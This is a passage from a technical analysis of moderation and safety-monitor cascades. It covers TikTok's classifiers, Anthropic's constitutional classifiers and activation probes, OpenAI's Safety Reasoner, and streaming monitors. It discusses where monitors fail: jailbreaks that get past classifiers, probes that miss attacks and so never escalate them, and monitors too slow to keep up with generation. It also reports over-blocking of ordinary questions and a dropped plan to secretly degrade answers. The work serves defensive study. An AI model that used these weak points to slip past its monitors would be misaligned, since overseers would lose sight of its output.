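| Precision | Recall | Violations caught | False alarms |
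|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 474 | 53 |
| 80% | 67% | 667 | 167 |
| 70% | 76% | 756 | 324 |

TikTok sets its thresholds for automatic action at 90% precision, where the classifier misses more than half of the violations. Human moderators review the less certain cases. Their work gets less productive as the threshold falls. Going from 80% to 70% precision catches 89 more violations but adds 157 false alarms.

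For matching, the paper's summary gives 76% recall at 80% precision, while its detailed results give 66%.

In a long-running live experiment, the classifier reduced views of unwanted streams by about 4%, and matching reduced them by a further 2 to 4%. TikTok presumably kept its other checks running for both groups of users, so the total of 6 to 8% is the system's additional effect, which could explain why it seems small given the system's high recall. For one of the shorter tests, the paper reports that an upgrade to the classifier cut views by 1.2% but gives a confidence interval of about 0.09% to 0.15%, so either at least one of these figures is wrong or they are in different units.

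### Why views are a better measure than removals

The number of removals can rise because the software has improved, because users are posting more violations, or because the software is wrongly removing more harmless videos. An experiment that compares views in two random groups avoids confusing an increase in violations with better software, since the increase affects both groups.

Removals also give the same weight to a stream with no audience as to a popular one. If 99 unwanted streams have 10 viewers each and another has 10,000, removing the popular one prevents about ten times as many views as removing all the others. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) therefore describe how Pinterest, an image-sharing service, measures prevalence:

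Prevalence = views of violating content ÷ all views

Pinterest looks for rule-breaking content in a daily sample of what users saw, rather than relying on its moderation software's verdicts, because those verdicts don't show what the software missed. The sample gives extra weight to popular and risky items, and Pinterest then corrects for that weighting. A language model labels the sample at less than a tenth of the cost of human labelling, and Pinterest checks the model's accuracy against people's decisions.

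Counting views also has limits, because it gives a view of a pirated film the same weight as a view of a suicide. It also leaves out copies that spread elsewhere, which did most of the damage after the Buffalo shooting.

### Training a small model to imitate a large one

In Yew and colleagues' tests, a large multimodal model was the most accurate, but TikTok considered it too expensive for live use. TikTok instead used the large model (the teacher) to train a small one (the student), a method called distillation. Human labels usually indicate only whether a clip breaks a rule. The teacher also gives a probability, such as 70%, from which the student can learn that a clip is borderline. TikTok also trains the student to produce internal representations similar to the teacher's. The teacher can provide these probabilities and representations for any number of clips without more human labels.

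At 80% precision, the livestream classifier had 57% recall without distillation and 67% with it, compared with 71% for the teacher. The student has only 75 million parameters and can process 87 clips a second on one A10, a modest data-center chip. The earlier example's 5 million daily broadcasts of 20 minutes each would produce 300 million clips, which 40 such chips could check if the clips arrived evenly through the day. A real platform would need more chips for busy hours and for preparing the audio and images, but checking every clip is practical with a model this small.

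Fan and colleagues used the same method to find copied videos. Their teacher model uses 25.4 trillion operations to compare two videos, and their student model uses 0.86 trillion. The paper reports a 35-fold reduction, but these figures give about 30. At 2,800 comparisons a second, the teacher would fully occupy about 710 chips that each perform 100 trillion operations a second, and the student would occupy 24.

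The full check takes less than 30 seconds. Finding the most similar earlier video takes about 12 seconds and running the student model takes only 2.8, so a faster model would hardly shorten the wait.

The saving comes with lower accuracy. At 80% precision, the teacher's recall was 76% and the distilled student's was 67%. The same student without distillation reached 57%, so distillation closed about half of the gap. A student with a visual component about eight times as large reached 70% without distillation, which suggests that a platform can also recover some recall by enlarging the student. In a live test, the distilled model reduced the view rate of copied videos by 2.5%.

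### What a transcript leaves out

Platforms can also save computation by transcribing speech before the moderation model receives it. The transcript leaves out tone of voice, screams and background noise. A phrase that was obviously a joke when spoken can look like a threat in the transcript and cause a false alarm.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, compared models given transcripts with models given the sound itself on TikTok's videos and live streams. They used PR-AUC, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, with 1 being perfect. For sexual content, the score rose from 0.447 with transcripts to 0.554 with sound. Replacing the transcript with sound accounted for less than half of that gain, and the rest came from retraining the whole model to use the sound. For violence, the score rose only from 0.559 to 0.580, which could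 be chance.

A model that transcribes speech better can be worse at moderation. The team compared two training mixtures with the same total budget. The model trained on the mixture that concentrated on speech recognition had an error rate of 20% on a multilingual speech test, compared with 30% for the other model. But it scored 0.459 on sexual content, while the other scored 0.565.

Cleaning the training data can cause failures too. Automatic filters tend to remove noisy recordings, clips in less common languages and clips whose sound and picture don't match well. Some of these are the unusual cases that a moderation model most needs to learn. Giving such examples more weight helps only if the filters leave some of each kind.

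### What the first stage misses

If 1,000 harmful videos enter a cascade and the first stage has 90% recall, only 900 reach the second stage, so even a perfect second stage can't raise overall recall above 90%. A second stage that catches 80% of those 900 gives an overall recall of 72%, and improving it to 95% raises that to 85.5%. To get past 90%, the company has to improve the first stage or have it send more videos to the second, which takes more computation. The first stage's recall also limits the cascades that AI companies use on their models' output.

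A test can easily hide this loss. TikTok took the 50,000 test videos for its ranker from the router's output, so the F1 score of 61.3 doesn't count anything the router missed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the router can cause missed detections but don't measure how many. In the example, a test of this kind would show 80% recall when the true figure was 72%.

To measure the misses, a platform has to check a random sample of the videos that the first stage discarded. Suppose 0.1% of TikTok's 240 million daily videos break a rule and the router misses a tenth of those. That leaves 24,000 violations among 234 million discarded videos, or one in 9,750. Finding 100 of them means checking about 975,000 videos. At the 47 cents per decision assumed earlier, human reviewers would cost about $458,000. At $1 per million tokens, a large model that reads 14,000 tokens of images per video would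 cost about $14,000. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would also flag nearly 1,000 harmless videos, which people could review in two or three shifts. The estimate of misses would still be too low if the large model missed some violations.

Running two different first stages in parallel raises the maximum share of violations the system can catch, because a violation is lost only if both stages miss it. If each missed 10% of violations independently, both would miss only 1%. In TikTok's livestream system, matching finds many violations that the classifier misses. In practice, two filters often fail on the same videos, particularly when both examine each short clip in isolation.

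Some harm can't be seen in any single clip. For *Distributed Implicit Harm*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) created videos from scenes that are harmless individually but convey something harmful, such as a racist comparison, in sequence. People judged 96% of these videos harmful when they watched them in full, but only 2.5% when they saw the scenes separately and out of order. A first stage that judges each scene separately would therefore be unlikely to escalate them.

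Large models often failed to detect these videos even when given them in full. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 18% of them, or 44% when it was also given a list of harm categories, and no model reached 45% without extra training. Newer models may do better, and training on such videos raised detection by more than 60 percentage points in the strongest cases. Training a cascade's second stage this way would help little unless the first stage also checked how the scenes fit together.

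## Anthropic and OpenAI: the share of compute spent on checking outputs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reduced the compute overhead of one set of checks from about 24% to about 1%. It uses a cascade, as TikTok does, but the first stage is a probe that needs almost no compute. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has used up to 16% of total compute in some launches on a monitor that reasons about a written policy. The two percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Neither accounts for harmless requests that are blocked.

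### Two classifiers for every exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. One checks the user's prompt. A second checks the answer while the model writes it, and stops the answer if its score passes a threshold. Both are language models that Anthropic trained on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden requests. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get past a model's safeguards on almost any question in a field such as chemical weapons.

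The classifiers in an early Anthropic prototype were as large as the model they guarded and, with thresholds set very cautiously, blocked about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. For the next version, the team used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, added many more examples of harmless requests and adjusted the thresholds. In an automated test, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The new classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased compute by 23.7%.

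Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% from Anthropic's list prices instead of measuring how long its chips were busy. They sampled 1,000 exchanges, which had on average 19,323 tokens of input and 607 tokens of output. Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens at the time, and Haiku cost $0.80 per million input tokens. For a million exchanges:

Model = 19,323 × $3 + 607 × $15 = $67,074

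Classifiers = (19,323 + 607) × $0.80 = $15,944

The classifiers therefore add 23.8%, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. By the same method, classifiers as large as Sonnet would have added 89%.

Nearly all of the classifiers' cost comes from reading long prompts, which make up 97% of the tokens. In an exchange with 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the classifiers would add only 9% to the cost, because the main model's output tokens cost far more than its input tokens. An overhead figure from one product can therefore be badly wrong for another. List prices also include a profit margin, so they reflect the relative computation of the two models only if their margins are similar.

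### Reusing the model's own computation

A separate classifier has to read the whole conversation, even though the main model has already read it. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a monitor could reuse the results of that first reading. A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and the activations from each layer carry information about the text's meaning, including signs that it is dangerous.

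The cheapest method is a linear probe:

P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations and w is a list of learned weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to turn the sum into a probability. Training the probe sets w and b and leaves the main model unchanged.

A method that uses more compute copies the model's final layer and retrains the copy as a classifier. The earlier layers run only once, and their output goes to both the original final layer and the copy, so the monitor adds only about one layer of computation.

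| Monitor | Compute overhead | Detection of harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier, a quarter of the model's size | 25% | Good |
| Copy of the final layer, retrained | About 4% | Slightly better than the 25% classifier |
| Probe | About 0.1% | Between separate classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |

Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret, so the 4% and 0.1% are only illustrations. Their order of magnitude is reliable, since one layer of a model with dozens of layers can't use more than a few percent of the model's compute.

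The retrained layer probably does well because it uses the larger model's internal representation of the text. It did worse on examples similar to the training data than fully trained classifiers that matched it in the final test. Its advantage was on unfamiliar prompts, which matter most when people are trying to get past the monitor.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also used the probe as the first stage of a cascade, with a classifier as large as the main model as the second. This took less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything, and detection was almost as good. If the probe sends 5% of harmless prompts to the classifier, the overhead is still 0.1% + 5% × 100% = 5.1%. To reduce it much further, a company needs a smaller second-stage classifier or a probe with fewer false alarms.

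The study covered only prompts, not answers, and only biological weapons. Its harmful test prompts included attacks designed against other classifiers. Attacks designed to fool this probe might succeed more often, and the second stage can't catch prompts the probe doesn't escalate.

### Four systems and their relative cost

Anthropic has published results from a system that uses a probe on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares this system with three earlier designs, setting the compute used by separate input and output classifiers to 100. The third column of the table converts the paper's figures into compute overhead, assuming that 100 corresponds to the previous year's 23.7%.

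| System | Relative cost | Calculated overhead | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 23.7% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 35.6% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 6.6% | 0.036% |
| Probe, followed by a classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the question, because some answers can be recognized as harmful only in context. Testers found serious weaknesses in it less than half as often as in the separate classifiers. It used 50% more compute because a model the size of Haiku replaced the smaller model that had checked the answers.

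That increase is surprisingly large, given that answers made up only 3% of the tokens in the 2025 sample. The 2025 estimate assumed that the output classifier reads each finished answer once. Checking an answer repeatedly while the model writes it may take considerably more compute, in which case the 23.7% figure was too low.

The cascade added a first-stage classifier that used about a third as much compute as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses 0.33 + 10% × 1 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the paper's figure. Compute fell from 150 to 27.8, a factor of 5.4. A newer classifier model and more efficient software had already cut it to a third, so the cascade accounts for a factor of about 1.8.

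Since the first stage now used most of the monitoring compute, Anthropic replaced it with a probe. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Running the second stage on all traffic would take about 50 units of compute on the paper's scale, so running it on 5.5% should take about 2.8. The reported figure is a little higher, at 3.5, perhaps because suspicious exchanges are longer than average.

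The probe has to give a score after every token, but each training label applied to a whole exchange. If a harmful exchange opens with a friendly greeting, ordinary training would penalize the probe for rating the greeting harmless. The team therefore gave most weight to the tokens at which the probe was most confident of harm. It also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not set off an alarm.

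On recorded attacks, the probe almost matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two made different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than either alone. When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier.

Red-teamers, whom Anthropic invited to attack the system, found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers. Anthropic calls the new system its most robust so far, but the evidence for that is thin. At the old rate, the testers would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time by luck. There is stronger evidence that the new system uses much less compute and is at least not obviously weaker.

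### From a 40-fold saving to 1%

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report a saving of about 40 times, comparing the new system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four (150 ÷ 3.5 = 43). The 23.7% figure is for the separate classifiers, and compared with those the saving is 29 times (100 ÷ 3.5). Dividing 23.7% by 29 gives 0.8%, which is consistent with the "roughly 1%" in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

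The match is not exact, because the separate classifiers in the 2026 paper were not identical to those of 2025. Anthropic also gives the 1% figure for traffic to Claude Opus 4, but it measured the 0.05% refusal rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4 cost five times as much per token as Sonnet 4.5, and the same monitor adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model.

The 2025 price method gives a rough estimate of the difference. Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million input tokens. If it read 5.5% of exchanges, at their 2025 length, it would add 1.6% to the cost of Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3% to that of Opus 4. Anthropic's 1% falls between these figures, so it is a reasonable rule of thumb for a large model but not a precise figure for every Claude model.

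### Refusal rates that aren't comparable

Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals. The arithmetic is correct, but the two rates come from different kinds of measurement.

The 0.38% is the increase in the refusal rate when Sharma and colleagues added the classifiers, measured on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 more refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the increase was not statistically significant. These classifiers looked only for chemical weapons. A version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic.

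The 0.05% is a share of queries, not conversations. If each conversation contains five queries and the flags are spread evenly, up to 0.25% of conversations contain a refusal. The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment, a trial in which a system normally judges real traffic without blocking any of it. Users may rephrase a refused question and be refused again, and a shadow deployment leaves out these repeats.

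The 2026 paper's figures for the other three systems come from each system's first week in use. By that measure, the refusal rate was already down to 0.073% with separate classifiers. The new system's rate is about a third lower than that, not 87% lower. It is higher than the 0.036% rate of the cascade of two classifiers, though the traffic was different. The probe saved a great deal of computation but may have slightly increased refusals.

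At 100 million queries a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 50,000 refusals a day, and nearly all of them could be mistakes because harmful queries are so rare.

### Why a probe needs access to the model

Probes are cheap only for whoever runs the model, because they use the model's activations, which exist briefly on the computers that generate the text. A customer who rents the model over the internet receives only the text, so they have to pay for a separate classifier. Someone who runs an openly published model has the activations and can build a probe.

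Even a company with full access must build the probe into its inference engine, the software that runs the model for many users at once. Continuous monitoring is otherwise impractical, according to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). Most tools for reading activations are meant for research and don't run in such engines. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes free software that does and can stop a request before the model produces the next token.

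A probe, which is a classifier that reads a model's activations, fits only one model, because another model's activations have different meanings. A developer therefore has to train a new probe for every release, while a text classifier can guard several models. Probes are spreading despite this extra work. OpenAI added them to its defenses against cyberattacks when it released GPT-5.6, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes for Google's models.

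Live video platforms have nothing comparable for human broadcasters. A platform receives pictures and sound but can't read what is happening in the broadcaster's brain. TikTok's embeddings resemble activations, but TikTok has to run a model on each video to produce them. The closest a platform could come is to attach a probe to a model it already runs on every stream for another purpose, such as writing captions. That would avoid processing the video a second time but would reveal nothing about what the broadcaster plans to do next.

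### OpenAI's monitor that reads the policy

OpenAI uses a monitor called Safety Reasoner, which receives the written policy together with the content and works through how the policy applies before giving a verdict. OpenAI trained it by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. An ordinary classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without being given the rules behind the labels, so changing a rule means retraining it. With Safety Reasoner, OpenAI can edit the policy instead, which takes less time.

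OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a cascade for areas such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers with high recall first pick out content on these topics. Safety Reasoner then sorts that content into detailed categories, which determine how the system responds.

Recognizing a topic is easier than recognizing bad intentions, so a topic filter can achieve high recall with a small model. But it also escalates students' biology homework, so its escalation rate depends on how popular the topic is. Anthropic's probe targets harmful exchanges and doesn't need to escalate most homework.

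Reasoning increases the compute needed for each check because the monitor has to generate text as well as process it, whereas a trained classifier generates at most one token. When Sharma and colleagues asked language models to reason before judging, the input monitor generated 233 tokens on average and the output monitor generated 250, which together equal 80% of the tokens in the average answer.

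For images and for Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, Safety Reasoner checks the output in steps and can block it during generation. Stopping early saves the computation needed for the rest of the video, but the checks use more than this saves. If OpenAI blocked 1% of videos a quarter of the way through, it would save only 0.75% of the computation used for generation. The main benefit is that the user never sees the finished video.

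OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of monitoring compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns what the real risks are. In some recent launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute.

OpenAI also published two models that work the same way, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which anyone can download. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate, so training one may be worth the extra work for complex risks. It also says that reasoning takes too much time and computation to apply to everything on a platform. OpenAI therefore filters content first, and sometimes runs Safety Reasoner as a check afterwards so that users don't have to wait.

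In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), models were tested on applying several policies to the same text. The larger public model got every verdict right for 46.3% of texts, the smaller one for 43.6%, and Safety Reasoner for 52.2%. These scores understate accuracy on each policy, because one wrong verdict makes the whole answer count as wrong. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would score 46%.

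The smaller model has about a sixth as many parameters but scored almost as well. On two public tests with simpler tasks, it matched or slightly beat the larger one. For a company that pays for every check, the larger model would rarely be worth the extra cost on tasks like these.

### Why 1% and 16% can't be compared

Anthropic's 1% covers a single system that checks text for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's 16% covers safety reasoning across a whole launch, which can involve self-harm and many other subjects, and OpenAI also uses Safety Reasoner on images and video. Checking for ten kinds of harm may take less than ten times the compute of checking for one, since a single reading can check content against several policies, but the company will escalate more content.

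The 1% is also a typical value, while the 16% is the highest OpenAI reached, in launches when it was being especially careful. OpenAI hasn't published an average, and the share could be far lower after it relaxes its policies.

The percentages also have different denominators. Anthropic divides the compute used for monitoring by the compute used to generate the answers. OpenAI gives a share of "total compute", which presumably includes the monitoring itself. If so, 16 units go to safety reasoning for every 84 used for other work, an overhead of 16 ÷ 84 = 19%. That is close to Anthropic's 23.7% in 2025. But OpenAI doesn't define the total, and if it includes work besides answering users, the overhead would be higher.

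OpenAI's figure covers only the reasoning, not the small classifiers that run first. The Anthropic figure covers both stages of one cascade but leaves out Anthropic's other monitors. Neither includes the wages of people who investigate accounts or write policies.

A fair comparison would need both companies to report the compute used by all their monitors, on the same kind of traffic, as a percentage of the compute used for generation. Until they do, the 1% is best read as the share used by one well-optimized check for a narrow danger, and the 16% as the share a company will temporarily devote to monitoring when it is unsure how people will use a new product.

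### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with monitors for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds a fourth area, the development of advanced AI models, and says that the new classifiers supplement the existing ones for chemical and biological weapons.

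When one of the new classifiers flags a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's early data. That is up to a hundred times the earlier 0.05%, but the true difference is smaller because a session can contain many queries.

Anthropic could accept so many flags because each one does less damage than a refusal. If a user loses the full value of an answer when refused, but only a fifth of it when the weaker model answers, the company can flag five times as many harmless requests for the same total loss. The method works only if the weaker model can't give dangerous help, which is why the classifiers for weapons still block some requests outright.

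The losses were still large enough to annoy customers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch. Anthropic had also planned to secretly lower the quality of its answers to requests about developing advanced AI models, but dropped the plan after two days of criticism. Hidden interventions would also have made false positives harder to find, since users can't report mistakes they don't know about.

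Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. A more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). After the release, the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, made new training data and retrained it. In August, these changes reduced switches in biology by about 85%. No figure for compute overhead includes the weeks of skilled work they took.

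An 85% reduction in one subject reduces the total by less than 85%. If biology caused half of the switches, the share of affected sessions would fall from 5% to about 2.9%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) again reports 85% fewer interventions in biology with Fable 5.1 in September. This is probably the same improvement. Some users would also see about 60% fewer interventions in cybersecurity.

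The founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. The lost revenue can easily exceed the cost of running the monitor. If a monitor adds 1% to the cost of generating answers but reduces revenue by 2%, a developer should be willing to spend several times as much compute on a monitor with fewer false positives.

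Users also pay for some false positives directly. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for certain requests that it blocked before the model wrote anything, including those flagged for biology. The charge was meant to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive, and it applied only in the categories where false positives were rarest. If a classifier stops an answer partway, the customer pays for the input and the text already delivered.

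OpenAI also switches models when its monitors detect suspicious cybersecurity work in Codex, its programming tool. It sends the request to the less capable GPT-5.2 (*Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, 2026). After repeated flags, OpenAI may send all of an account's requests there. Programmers have reported dozens of cases in which ordinary work triggered the switch.

Both companies let some professionals apply for access with fewer restrictions. OpenAI offers this to security researchers, whose legitimate work often looks like an attack. A monitor limited to one conversation can't determine whether someone testing a server for weaknesses has permission, however much compute it uses. Checking that person's identity and employer once can prevent hundreds of later false alarms.

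## Monitors that must keep up with text as it is generated

A monitor can read a model's answer once it is complete, or piece by piece while the model is writing. Reading in pieces lets the user see the beginning sooner, but the monitor then has to work as fast as the model. One monitor published in June 2026 can keep up with about 278 tokens a second, while a commercial version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 generates up to 750. Companies have several ways to close that gap, but making a monitor accurate on unfinished text is harder.

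### Three ways to time the check

A company that wants no unchecked text to reach the user can hold the whole answer until the monitor has read it. It can instead pause the model after each sentence and show the sentence once the monitor approves it. Or it can let the model write the next sentence while the monitor reads the last one, still showing only approved sentences. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, built a monitor for this parallel arrangement and gave formulas for the total time under all three:

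Check at the end = N/v + D

Pause after each sentence = N/v + M × D

Check in parallel = N/v + (M − 1) × max(0, D − s) + D

Here N is the number of tokens in the answer, M the number of sentences, v the model's speed in tokens per second and D the time for one check. The model takes s = N ÷ (M × v) seconds to write one sentence. The term max(0, D − s) is the extra time the user waits if a check takes longer than writing the next sentence, and zero otherwise. The last check always adds its full length, because the model has nothing left to write while it runs.

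In the paper's example, an average answer has 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and each check takes 36 milliseconds. At 50 tokens a second, the model takes 200 milliseconds to write a sentence, so every check but the last finishes while the model is still writing. Parallel checking takes 3.2 + 0.036 = 3.24 seconds, and pausing for each check takes 3.2 + 16 × 0.036 = 3.78 seconds. At 1,000 tokens a second, the model writes a sentence in 10 milliseconds and then waits another 26 milliseconds for the monitor, so parallel checking takes 0.16 + 15 × 0.026 + 0.036 = 0.59 seconds.

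| Method | First sentence at 50 tokens/s | Whole answer at 50 tokens/s | First sentence at 1,000 tokens/s | Whole answer at 1,000 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check at the end | 3.24 s | 3.24 s | 0.20 s | 0.20 s |
| Pause after each sentence | 0.24 s | 3.78 s | 0.05 s | 0.74 s |
| Check in parallel | 0.24 s | 3.24 s | 0.05 s | 0.59 s |

At the lower speed, parallel checking is clearly best, because the user sees the first sentence after a quarter of a second and the last one no later than with a single check at the end. At the higher speed, a single check delivers the whole answer in 0.20 seconds, by which time parallel checking has released only five of the 16 sentences.

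The break-even speed is the number of tokens in a sentence divided by the time for one check, or 10 ÷ 0.036 = 278 tokens a second. Above that speed, the total time for parallel checking simplifies to s + M × D. A faster model hardly helps, because s is already tiny and the text still reaches the user at 278 tokens a second. The example takes 0.59 seconds at 1,000 tokens a second and 0.58 at 3,000.

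A person reading the answer would not notice the delay, because 160 tokens are about 120 words and take half a minute to read. It matters more for long answers and for programs that can't continue until they have the text.

Yu and colleagues calculated these delays by replaying answers at simulated speeds, so a live service may behave differently. Their "sentences" are also short, because the software cuts the text at commas as well as at full stops. With portions of 20 tokens, the break-even speed would double to 556 tokens a second, provided that each check took no longer. Near the break-even speed, the real delay would be somewhat longer than the formula gives, because some sentences are much shorter than average and leave the monitor less time. (At 320 tokens a second, the paper reports an added delay of 102.5 milliseconds, while its formula gives 107.)

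### How fast commercial models write

*Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports that a version of GPT-5.6 running on Cerebras chips generates up to 750 tokens a second. In August 2026 this version was available only to selected customers. Er, who works for Cerebras, also writes that it is 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5 and 5 times as fast as the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.8. The first two rows of the table give the speeds these ratios imply.

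| System | Tokens per second | Time to write 10 tokens | Can a 36 ms check keep up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | about 68 | 147 ms | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | about 150 | 67 ms | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | up to 750 | 13 ms | No |
| Gimlet Cloud on Cerebras chips | up to 3,000 (goal) | 3 ms | No |

The last row is a target that Gimlet, a cloud-computing company, announced with Cerebras in October. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*, the combined system already runs in private deployments, but it may not have reached 3,000 tokens a second.

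Very fast generation is no longer limited to unusual chips or a few customers. GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast runs on Nvidia's graphics processors and is available to developers through OpenAI's API. Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that it is up to eight times as fast as the standard mode, but doesn't give its speed in tokens per second. At eight times the speed, it would pass the break-even point if the standard mode generated more than 35 tokens a second.

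### The decision ratio

Some monitors judge the text after every token instead of every sentence. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, measure whether such a monitor keeps pace with the decision ratio:

Decision ratio = monitor time per decision ÷ generation time per token

A monitor with a ratio below 1 finishes each decision before the next token is ready. Suppose a monitor needs 20 milliseconds per decision. Its ratio is 0.2 with a model that takes 99.2 milliseconds per token, so it is idle most of the time, but the ratio rises to 2 with a model that takes 9.8 milliseconds per token.

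Kavumba and colleagues measured those speeds for two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Their StreamGuard monitors took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds, so all of them kept pace with both models. The monitor closest to falling behind was as large as the smaller Llama and had a ratio of 0.97.

The larger Llama's speed works out to only 10 tokens a second, far slower than the commercial systems in the table, partly because it ran on ordinary research software. At 750 tokens a second, a model takes 1.33 milliseconds per token, and the same monitors would have ratios between 1.8 and 7.1. Better software would also speed up the monitors, so the true ratios might be lower.

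In this arrangement the user sees each token immediately, so a slow monitor lets harmful text through. Kavumba and colleagues estimate how many more tokens the user sees before the verdict arrives by rounding the ratio up to a whole number and subtracting 1, or by subtracting 1 without rounding. For the 20-millisecond monitor and the faster Llama, the estimate is one or two tokens.

That estimate covers a single decision. If the monitor judges every token one at a time at a ratio of 2, it also builds a backlog, as Freeman's video filter would if analyzing a segment took longer than playing it. The model would write the 450th token after 4.4 seconds, and the monitor would reach it after 9 seconds. A monitor can avoid the backlog by judging several waiting tokens together, since a language model can read a few tokens in nearly the same time as one.

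### Ways to keep up with a faster model

The same remedy works for sentences. At 1,000 tokens a second, the model writes 36 tokens during each 36-millisecond check. The monitor would keep pace if it read 40 tokens at a time instead of 10 and each check took no longer. The user would see the first portion after 0.08 seconds and the whole answer after 0.20. A single check at the end would show the whole answer just as quickly, but the user would wait longer to see the start.

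A company can also run several copies of the monitor. Each check needs only the text so far, not the verdict on the previous sentence, so four copies could take turns and handle 1,000 tokens a second. At 3,000 tokens a second, the company would need 11 copies. This adds little to the total computation because the number of checks per answer stays the same, but the company needs more chips at once.

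A third remedy is to reuse the model's own computation, as Anthropic's probe does. The monitor in *PGuard* (2026) scores the text in the same step that predicts the next token, so it speeds up when the model does. It can pass flagged text to a slower monitor that reasons about it. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes another small monitor, with 16 million trainable parameters, that combines signals from several layers of a language model and checks each token before release.

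Fast generation also makes it more practical to wait for the whole answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) argues that holding back an answer until it is complete loses the speed advantage of showing text as the model writes it. That is a serious drawback at 50 tokens a second, when a 1,600-token answer takes 32 seconds. At 1,000 tokens a second, the same answer takes 1.6 seconds, and many users would accept that wait.

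A single check also takes less compute. In the example of 16 sentences, a monitor that starts from the beginning at each check reads the user's question 16 times and a total of 1,360 tokens of the answer instead of 160. It can avoid most of this rereading by storing its earlier work.

Stopping harmful answers early saves less computation than the checks use, as with OpenAI's videos. In Yu and colleagues' most favorable test, it saved 451 tokens per harmful answer. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, the saving averages less than half a token across all answers.

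### False alarms on unfinished text

A monitor that judges finished answers well can do badly on unfinished ones. WildGuard, an open monitor designed for finished answers, scored an F1 of 95.4 out of 100 on Yu and colleagues' test set when it read each answer in full. When it read the same kind of answers one sentence at a time, it raised at least one false alarm on 45% of the harmless ones.

A monitor that checks text as it is generated can make a mistake at every sentence, as a video monitor can at every frame. The opening of a harmless answer can also look suspicious without the context that follows. For example, a warning about a scam may begin by explaining how the scam works.

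SentGuard is a 4-billion-parameter language model. Its developers trained it on both complete and partial answers. For each harmful training answer, they marked the sentence where the harm first appeared. They labeled partial answers that ended before that point as safe and those that ended after it as unsafe. The table shows averages over five test sets. A safe answer counts as a false alarm if the monitor flags it at any point.

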